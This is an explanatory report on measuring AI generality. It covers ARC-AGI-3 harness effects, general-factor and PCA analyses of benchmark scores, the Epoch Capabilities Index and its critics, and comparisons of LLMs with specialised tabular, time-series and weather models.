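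Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each company designed for its own. The table gives the results for both. The December results come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026).

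| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, revised in April | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

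The dispute began with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the harness caused much of the model's difficulty. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

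OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

Chollet replied that a harness is unfair if someone built it to solve the benchmark or if it contains knowledge of the benchmark's format, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. An earlier experiment with Duke University shows why he excludes purpose-built harnesses. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the builders had done the learning and it didn't carry over.

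The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge of the games, yet it greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness, achieved at maximum effort. The adapter's 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

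On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning effort (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps. If so, these scores partly measure how well a model performs when its private reasoning is discarded.

Which column to use depends on the claim. The adapter results are better for judging what a customer can do with a company's product, since the product has similar memory features. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models under identical conditions, and on it Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. That is a good reason not to compare Astra's 99.9% with another company's Standard score, but Google's Gemini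 4 Argon has since gained almost 48 points with its own adapter.

Measuring a trend requires testing every model on the same harness. A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses, and TNW later corrected its coverage for making the comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in under two months.

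### Practice before the test

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions to measure how much experience of a game a system needs before it can play well. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. As it played, Astra also made up a compact shorthand, which it used to record the game's rules and the positions of objects. These results are good evidence that the model can work out an unfamiliar game quickly once it starts playing.

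But the action count leaves out everything the model learned before the game began. Chollet's formula would count both its training text and any practice on similar games as experience. A model that had already practised on thousands of small puzzle games might need very few actions to learn another, and would look efficient only because the test doesn't count that practice.

This may have happened with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributes the model's high score to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning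 says this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Both explanations could be partly true, because practice on puzzle games might also improve general reasoning. To tell them apart, we would need to test the model on unfamiliar tasks that don't resemble puzzle games. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026) reported that users were complaining of failures in the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Those tasks require knowledge and reliability as well as learning, so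 the result doesn't show which of these the models lacked.

### Small networks built for the puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a neural network with two layers and seven million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that it solved 45% of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores were higher than those of most LLMs of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although TRM had less than 0.01% as many parameters.

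TRM works by revising a guess. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it starts with the puzzle, a first answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the existing notes, and then uses the notes to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, which lets a very small network do a long calculation and correct its earlier mistakes.

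TRM is a narrow system that can't translate a letter or explain a standing order, yet in 2025 it outscored general-purpose systems on ARC, a test meant to measure generality. Cognizant went further in September 2026 with a 75-million-parameter network, which it trained only on ARC data in about four hours on a single chip.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TRM (2025) | 45% | 8% |
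| Cognizant's network (2026) | 76% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The small networks lose most of their score on the harder puzzles, while Opus 5 loses very little. (Both small networks' ARC-AGI-1 scores are for the public puzzles, so they aren't strictly comparable with Opus 5's.) But results from ARC Prize's annual contest suggest that narrow systems can also do well on the harder test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest systems as "purpose-built" for the prize. The best of them scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, slightly above Opus 5. Faisal also reports that the winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the Standard harness, although the contest had its own rules and computing limits.

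A purpose-built system could also be an existing LLM that a team has adapted to the puzzles. These results still show that a high score on ARC-AGI isn't enough to establish that a system can do many kinds of task. A high score from GPT-6 Astra adds evidence that it can learn new rules. The evidence that it can do many kinds of task comes from other tests, which show that it can also write programs and solve mathematical problems.

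Chollet's formula allows for this because it measures efficiency only over a stated scope. If the scope is grid puzzles, Cognizant's network could rank above many LLMs that score about the same, because the LLMs needed vastly more training data. If the scope includes translation, algebra and letter-writing, the network has no skill at most of the tasks and its average is close to zero.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require systems to come up with new ideas. Once developers know the format, they can train general models for it or build narrow systems that only solve its tasks, as they did with the earlier versions.

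## What correlated benchmark scores show

No single test, including ARC-AGI, can establish how wide a system's abilities are. Another approach is to compare the results of many models on many tests. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so a single statistical dimension, the general factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores. A strong general factor does not prove that the models are general, because it describes how models differ from one another, not how many things each of them can do.

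### A small example

Suppose five models take four tests and get these scores, in per cent.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Remembering past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 70 | 0 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Here the correlation is 0.92 between mathematics and programming, 0.87 between mathematics and science, and 0.72 between programming and science.

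Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises such a table with fewer numbers. It first rescales the scores so that each test has the same variance, a measure of how much the scores differ. It then finds the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the total variance as possible. In this example the weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.57 for programming and 0.56 for science, so the component is close to a plain average. It accounts for 89% of the variance. The second component, which accounts for as much of the remainder as possible, covers 10%, and the third covers 1%.

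All five models score zero on the memory test, so it has no variance, and calculating its correlation with another test would mean dividing by zero. The first component therefore accounts for 89% of the variance with or without that test, even though none of the models can remember a conversation. Adding ten more tests that every model failed, or ten that every model passed, wouldn't change the figure either.

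General improvement can also leave the factor unchanged. If every model gained 10 points in mathematics, programming and science, all the correlations between benchmark scores would stay the same.

### Findings from real benchmarks

Psychologists have long found a general factor in people's test results. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) said this factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance and looked for a similar one in LLMs. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They called it "artificial general ability" rather than AGI because it is still disputed whether LLMs show intelligence or only achievement.

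Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor accounting for 75% of the variance in 156 LLMs' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. They also gave ten models picture puzzles from human intelligence testing, in which the solver picks the shape that completes a three-by-three grid. Scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but the result illustrates that a general factor summarizes only the tests it was computed from.

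Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, between pairs of 17 benchmarks. Every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. (Epoch AI's notes on the analysis give the two figures the other way round, but only this order fits its statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) Some of this correlation comes from the span of release dates. Two benchmarks that both have results for models from 2019 to 2025 will rank those models similarly whatever they test, because the newest models beat the oldest at nearly everything.

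In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounts for only about half the variance. This figure may be lower because the tests are more varied and include watching videos, operating a computer and running a factory in a game. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to long computer tasks and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Many models had no results on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from similar cases. This probably makes the scores look more uniform than they are.

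We can't rank these studies by their percentages. PCA divides up all the variance, while factor analysis, which produced the 66% and the 75%, sets aside the part specific to each test. The number of tests also matters. Even if the tests are completely unrelated, the first component accounts for at least a quarter of the variance on four tests and at least a tenth on ten. Not every analysis finds a single factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 LLMs on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors explained the results better than one.

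Because benchmark scores are correlated, a few results can predict many others. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 LLMs to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted a statistical model to 55 of the LLMs and tested it on the other ten. From a new LLM's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, they could predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. A version of the statistical model with several abilities predicted better than a version with one, so a single general factor left out some information useful for prediction. Their main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

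### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score for general capability. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks so that it can compare models released too far apart for any single benchmark to suit both. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because older models mostly have results on easy benchmarks and newer ones on hard benchmarks.

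Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the solution to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

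*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. If the slope is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, 73% when it is one unit above and 88% when it is two units above.

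Suppose an old model scores 27% on an old benchmark, and a newer model scores 73% on that benchmark and 27% on a new one. A third model, tested only on the new benchmark, scores 73%. With slopes of 1, the second model is two units above the first and the third is two units above the second, so the third is four units above the first, though they share no benchmark. The real calculation does this for all the models and benchmarks at once, and estimates the slopes too.

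The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Estimates for other models carry some uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6, so it could be slightly better or worse than GPT-5.

A higher ECI shows that a model gets higher scores or does well on harder benchmarks, but it doesn't show how many kinds of task improved. Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty and a slope of 1, and a model scores 50% on both. Its successor still scores 50% on the first but gets 88% on the second. No single capability value fits both results exactly. A least-squares fit predicts 69% on both, which puts the successor's capability 0.8 units above the original model's. A successor that scored 69% on both would get the same increase,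 even though it improved on two benchmarks instead of one.

Scores on the component benchmarks have tended to rise together, so a large gain in the ECI probably reflects progress on several of them. We would have to check the separate scores to confirm this. The index is also limited to LLMs, and a task that all of them fail does not help distinguish between them.

### Lewis's objection to the units

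Epoch AI treats the scale as linear. According to its *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that the size of a step comes from the choice of the logistic curve. Under that curve, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and moving from 27% to 88% counts as three, but other curves can fit the results about as well. He compares this with IQ, where the tester's choice of a bell curve sets the distance between 85 and 100.

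Lewis accepts that a different curve would not change the broad picture much. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so most of its information is in their order. He is more worried that people design benchmarks around current models. A benchmark attracts interest if it separates today's best systems, and new benchmarks from 2024 onward mostly tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time.

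The ECI rose faster from about mid-2024. If the tests had shifted towards what the new models did best, the index could have sped up without a matching acceleration in other abilities. Lewis supports this explanation with an estimate that benchmarks released from 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Lewis suspects that both have the same flaw, but describes his case as far from conclusive.

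Steeper slopes could also mean that the newer benchmarks are better tests. But the objection matters for generality even if the acceleration was real, because as coding and mathematics make up more of the index, we learn less from it about other kinds of work. The ECI can show that one model is ahead of another on the benchmarks it includes, but a claim that one jump was twice as large as another depends on the curve.

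### Four axes instead of one

An unofficial extension of the ECI, published online in September 2026, replaces the single capability with four. Its developers wanted to put people on the same scale as models. Most people get nearly every abstract puzzle right but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. A single capability score can't account for both results.

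The benchmarks that most clearly define the four axes suggest that one measures abstract puzzle-solving, another scientific knowledge and reasoning, a third performance on long tasks such as software projects, and the fourth performance on older question-and-answer tests. The developers estimated that the best models had surpassed every group of people on science, including experts. They estimated that the models were roughly level with skilled generalists on long tasks, and had probably surpassed average people but not experts on abstract puzzles. The four-axis version was much better than the one-axis version at predicting scores that weren't used to fit it.

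This comes closer to measuring breadth, because it could show a model advancing on one axis and standing still on another. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and when the developers repeated the calculation without further assumptions, it produced different sets of axes. They had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Because of the second assumption, some of the apparent progress on a sparsely tested axis may come from the method rather than the models. The developers therefore left the axis for older question-and-answer tests out of their forecasts, since no frontier model had taken the tests that define it.

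### Krakauer's falling general factor

Krakauer asks whether the general factor has become stronger over time. He argues that if AI were approaching general intelligence, a single component should come to account for performance across tasks. He collected results for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so his main comparison over time uses the 22 models with scores on all four of MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). The table shows his results for each period.

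| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his account, the factor was strongest when every developer took the same approach of training larger models on more data. It weakened once developers began to specialise in models that reason at length, use tools or concentrate on code.

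The last figure is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer repeatedly shuffled the scores on each test among the models to see how large a first component chance could produce. With seven models and four tests, about one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more. Chance should produce figures that high more often with four models, so the 64% could well have come from unrelated scores. He acknowledges that he had too few models to run the shuffling test for this period and that the second factor he sees in it is only a description. In every group of models large enough to test, the first component was stronger than chance would produce, but the second was not.

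His other calculation adds the models one at a time in order of release and recomputes the first component at each step. Its share stays above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This is consistent with the table because the growing sample always contains the early models, which do badly on every test, and the contrast between them and later models keeps the correlations high.

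The fall between the second and third periods has better support. With GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) as a fifth benchmark, the share falls from 92% to 77%, based on seven models in each period. But seven is still a small sample, and the tests were also becoming too easy. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, and differences between models shrink as their scores approach 100%.

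Correlations between test scores weaken when models differ less in ability, even if nothing else changes. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, and each adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 400/(400 + 25) = 0.94. If later models' abilities have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation falls to 25/(25 + 25) = 0.50. The general factor is then much weaker, although no model has specialised. Krakauer recognises that saturated tests lose their value for this kind of analysis, but his comparison between periods can't separate this effect from specialisation.

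He also removes the first component and finds that the remaining correlations among the five benchmarks average −0.24. He concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. But removing the component would produce a similar average through arithmetic alone. When the first component weights the tests nearly equally, what is left of each model's scores adds up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one test requires negative ones elsewhere. If the remainders on five tests sum to zero and vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programs (0.53), which suggests two groups of related skills.

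### A weaker factor with more capable systems

Even a well-established fall in the general factor would not mean that AI systems were becoming narrower. Suppose model E in the small example learns to remember past conversations and scores 60 on the memory test, while every other score stays the same. One model has gained an ability and none has got worse. But scores on the memory test now vary, so the test enters the calculation, and the first component's share falls from 89% to 81%.

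The factor can also fall when every new model is better than every old one. Suppose three later models score 98, 95 and 92 in mathematics and 92, 95 and 98 in programming. Each beats all five earlier models on both tests. Yet the correlation between the two tests among these three models is −1, because the models that score higher in mathematics score lower in programming.

Progress towards AGI may not show up as a single dominant component in benchmark scores. If several developers built models that got full marks on every test, the scores would have no variance and there would be no general factor to find. Krakauer himself describes the abilities of AI systems as expanding and diversifying, which fits a general factor that weakens while the range of tasks widens.

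### Why the scores correlate

The simplest explanation for the correlation is that later models are better at everything. Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below it. The average correlation on five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Release dates account for part of the pattern, but far from all of it.

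Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results on 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. Controlling for parameter count lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and it correlated with model size.

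Kearns proposes a statistical model that includes size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. In this model, the dominant factor splits into two, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Removing size but keeping the S-shaped relationship gives almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The split therefore seems to come from the change of scale that the S-shaped relationship introduces, so the number of general abilities we find depends partly on how we express the scores.

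Shared training data could also produce correlations. LLM developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and aim for good results on many of the same benchmarks. This overlap alone can't explain why some models do better than others on all benchmarks, since developers have access to much of the same text. But a developer with more money can buy better data for mathematics, coding and science, and its model will then rank highly on all three.

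The last possibility is a shared mechanism, some general ability inside the models that helps with every test. Krakauer argues that the best evidence against a purely statistical explanation is the strong first component among models released within a few months of each other. This is evidence against release dates as the explanation, but those models still differed in size and budget, which could still explain it. Psychologists have had the same argument about people for over a century. One of them, Godfrey Thomson, showed that tests can correlate without any general ability if they draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, equally variable and equally important, and each test depends on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their correlation will be about 36/60 = 0.6.

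Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve across the board because customers want many abilities and developers pay for them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The difference matters for the range of tasks AI can do, because in the deep world progress on benchmarks should carry over to tasks nobody has trained for, while in the contingent world it mostly wouldn't.

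Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The heavy spending on specialised training data, which Ng also describes, supports the same conclusion, though such training might still improve performance on other tasks.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data and checking whether their scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Selection could also skew the results, because a benchmark attracts more attention if the best models do badly on it. Scores on the picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used did not follow the general average, but the test dates from the 1930s, so similar puzzles may have been in the training data. The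 models may also have failed because they misread the images.

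## Comparing general models with specialised ones

Correlations between benchmark scores show how LLMs differ from one another. To find out whether a general model can replace a specialised one, we have to give both the same job. The bank could ask its chatbot to look for fraud in last month's payments and compare the answers with its fraud detector's. The result would depend partly on which payments the bank chose, what information it gave the chatbot and how well its engineers had built the detector.

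### Making the comparison fair

A test has to match the job the model will do. *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) describes two people who have the same card transactions. Alice investigates old cases, so she can hold back a random sample of transactions for testing. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to train a model on earlier transactions and test it on later ones. If he also used a random sample, the model could learn from transactions that came after the ones it was judging, and its score would be too high.

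A similar problem arises when records come in groups, such as patients from several hospitals, and the model will be used in a new hospital. When Purucker and colleagues split two grouped datasets at random instead of by group, about a quarter of all pairs of models swapped places in the ranking for one dataset, and about a fifth for the other.

The test data also have to be new to both systems. Suppose a specialised classifier gets 75% on any set of questions, while an LLM gets 60% on new questions and 100% on questions whose answers it has memorised. If the LLM has memorised the answers to half of the test, it scores 80% and seems to win by 5 points, although it would lose by 15 on new data.

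In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) found a way to detect memorised data. They removed one of the three species in a dataset of iris flowers from the training examples, then asked for the species of the removed flowers. A system that learns only from the examples can't give a label they don't contain, so it should score zero, as eight conventional methods did. Claude Opus 4.6 must have learned the answers before the test, because it got nearly all the labels right for the irises and for a set of breast tumours, and many of them for two other datasets.

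A weak system can score very well on a test if it has memorised the answers. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, tested BioMatrix-4B, a language model for proteins, on 200 protein structures. It scored 0.96 on the 15 proteins that were in its public training data and 0.28 on the other 185, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. If it had been tested only on those 15, it would have looked like one of the best structure predictors available.

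A weak baseline (the system that a new one has to beat) has a similar effect. Purucker and colleagues compared models pretrained for tables with conventional ones on 142 datasets. At default settings, the pretrained models ranked highest. But when the researchers tried 25 other settings for each conventional model and combined the resulting versions, the conventional models did better than the pretrained ones on large tables and grouped data. *TabArena* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also found that combining versions of a model could greatly improve results. A new system may therefore beat an untuned model mainly because the baseline is weak.

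Researchers should also state how many labelled examples each system had, because this can change which one scores higher. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) tested how well systems classified phrases as positive or negative. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (for example, the share of phrases labelled positive that are positive) with recall (the share of positive phrases that the system labels positive). DistilBERT, a small language model trained on 47,144 labelled phrases, scored 93.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.8% from instructions alone and 94.4% when the prompt included a few labelled phrases.

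Tools can also change the result. A chatbot that can run code could train its own fraud detector, and one with internet access could get the best move from a chess program. The test would then measure the LLM and its tools together instead of the LLM alone.

An LLM that marks answers may prefer those of a related model. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 99% of the grammar explanations written by GPT-5.4 and 94–95% of those from two small specialised models. The paper attributes the difference to this preference and recommends checking an LLM's marks against human ones.

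Comparisons should report cost and delay as well as accuracy. Valdes Gonzalez tested systems on sorting news articles into four topics. Sorting a million articles cost $6–$10 with small fine-tuned models and $276–$1,272 with prompted LLMs. At a million articles a day, the small models would cost about $2,000–$4,000 a year and the LLMs about $100,000–$460,000. The small models typically answered in 0.1–0.2 seconds and the LLMs in 0.3–1.4 seconds. In the slowest 1% of cases, one LLM configuration took more than five seconds, a long delay for a task such as approving a card payment.

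### Models pretrained for one kind of data

Some models are more general than a fraud detector but less general than an LLM. Developers pretrain them on many examples of one kind of data, such as tables, time series, weather records or protein sequences.

TabPFN, a family of models from the company Prior Labs, does this for tables. According to *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026), the developers of version 2 generated millions of artificial datasets, using random systems of cause and effect and random neural networks to produce the values. They trained the model to predict missing answers in these datasets. A user supplies a real table with known answers and some new rows, and the model predicts the answers for the new rows without any change to its weights.

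The bank could give TabPFN a table of past payments labelled genuine or fraudulent, and ask it whether a new payment is fraudulent. A hospital could use the same model to predict which patients will develop diabetes, but TabPFN can't write a letter to the customer or the patient.

TabPFN has itself become broader. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists limits of 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the first version, and a million rows and 6,000 columns for version 3.5. Versions 2 to 3 used one network to predict categories and another to predict numbers, while 3.5 uses a single network for both. It also performs better on tables that contain text and images. A model can therefore become more general within one kind of data without becoming anything like a chatbot.

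*Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) describes TimesFM, which learned from a large collection of real and artificial time series, and Chronos, which turns numbers into tokens and uses a language model's architecture. Both can forecast series that were not in their training data. Weather foundation models such as Microsoft's Aurora learn from atmospheric data, and developers can then adapt them to related tasks such as forecasting air pollution or ocean waves.

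The same model can count as general or narrow depending on the comparison. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* puts TabPFN in a "general" tier because XGBoost, the model it is compared with, needs training for every new table. TabPFN looks narrow next to an LLM, though it would do an enormous number of tasks if we counted every possible table as a separate one, just as the translation program did when we counted every language pair.

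### Tables of business and medical data

The usual method for tables is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the columns, such as whether a payment is above €500. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM are popular programs for this.

LLMs are much worse at this work without tools. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 all the training and test rows as text in a single prompt. They used 11 small datasets, after excluding those Claude had memorised and those that were uninformative. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common answer and 1 means matching the best conventional method on that dataset, Claude scored about 0.42.

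The number of columns made the biggest difference. Garnelo and Czarnecki mixed each dataset's columns into smaller or larger sets of new ones, and Claude was the only one of nine methods that got worse as the number of columns grew. With 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common answer. It could still read the table, because it found and copied the answer when they put it in one of up to 60 columns. They tested mainly one model, so newer LLMs may do better. Any LLM that can run code could also train a gradient-boosted model instead of predicting the answers itself.

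Earlier studies had similar results. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites two in which conventional methods beat LLMs, one on deaths from COVID-19 and one on a range of clinical predictions. Each of these studies used a different test, so we can't tell whether LLMs have been catching up.

TabPFN and other models pretrained for tables have become serious competitors to gradient-boosted trees. In the comparison by Purucker and colleagues, they were clearly best on half of the 142 datasets, matched the best conventional model on another 20%, and lost on the remaining 42. They tended to do poorly on datasets that had more than 100,000 training rows or required predictions for new groups, such as a new hospital.

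TabPFN-3.5 came out three months later. Prior Labs reports that on the same benchmark, the model's best version beat the strongest conventional model in 79% of comparisons, and that the standard version improved on TabPFN-3 for every type of dataset. Tuned conventional neural networks still did better on large and grouped datasets and on those that require predicting later records from earlier ones. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models even for grouped data.

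This is good evidence that the gap has narrowed, though it comes from the model's developer. Several of the benchmark's creators also work for Prior Labs, as they disclose. For some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models the column showing which group each row belonged to, which the benchmark's procedure removes. The claim about grouped data therefore needs a test in which every model gets the same columns.

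Results in particular industries are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3, a broader model, with the more specialised CatBoost, the strongest conventional method in its tests. TabPFN-3 predicted defaults better on 13 of 14 datasets and lenders' losses better on 6 of 7.

Large collections of hospital records still favour XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports these scores, where 1 is perfect.

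| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.792 | 0.759 |
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |

TabPFN-3's leads on diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence. XGBoost's leads on the intensive-care records are several times larger than that variation. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) also found that no neural network or pretrained model consistently beat XGBoost on eICU, which covers many hospitals.

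### Time series and weather

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a shop's daily sales. People can use an LLM to forecast a time series in two ways. They can paste the numbers into a prompt and ask what comes next, or they can build the LLM into a forecasting system and train that system on time series. Most research that claims that LLMs help with forecasting uses the second method, so it tests systems that are already partly specialised.

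We can check whether an LLM contributes anything to a forecasting system by removing it and seeing if the forecasts get worse. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) addressed this question. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sceptical studies often found that systems did about as well without the LLM.

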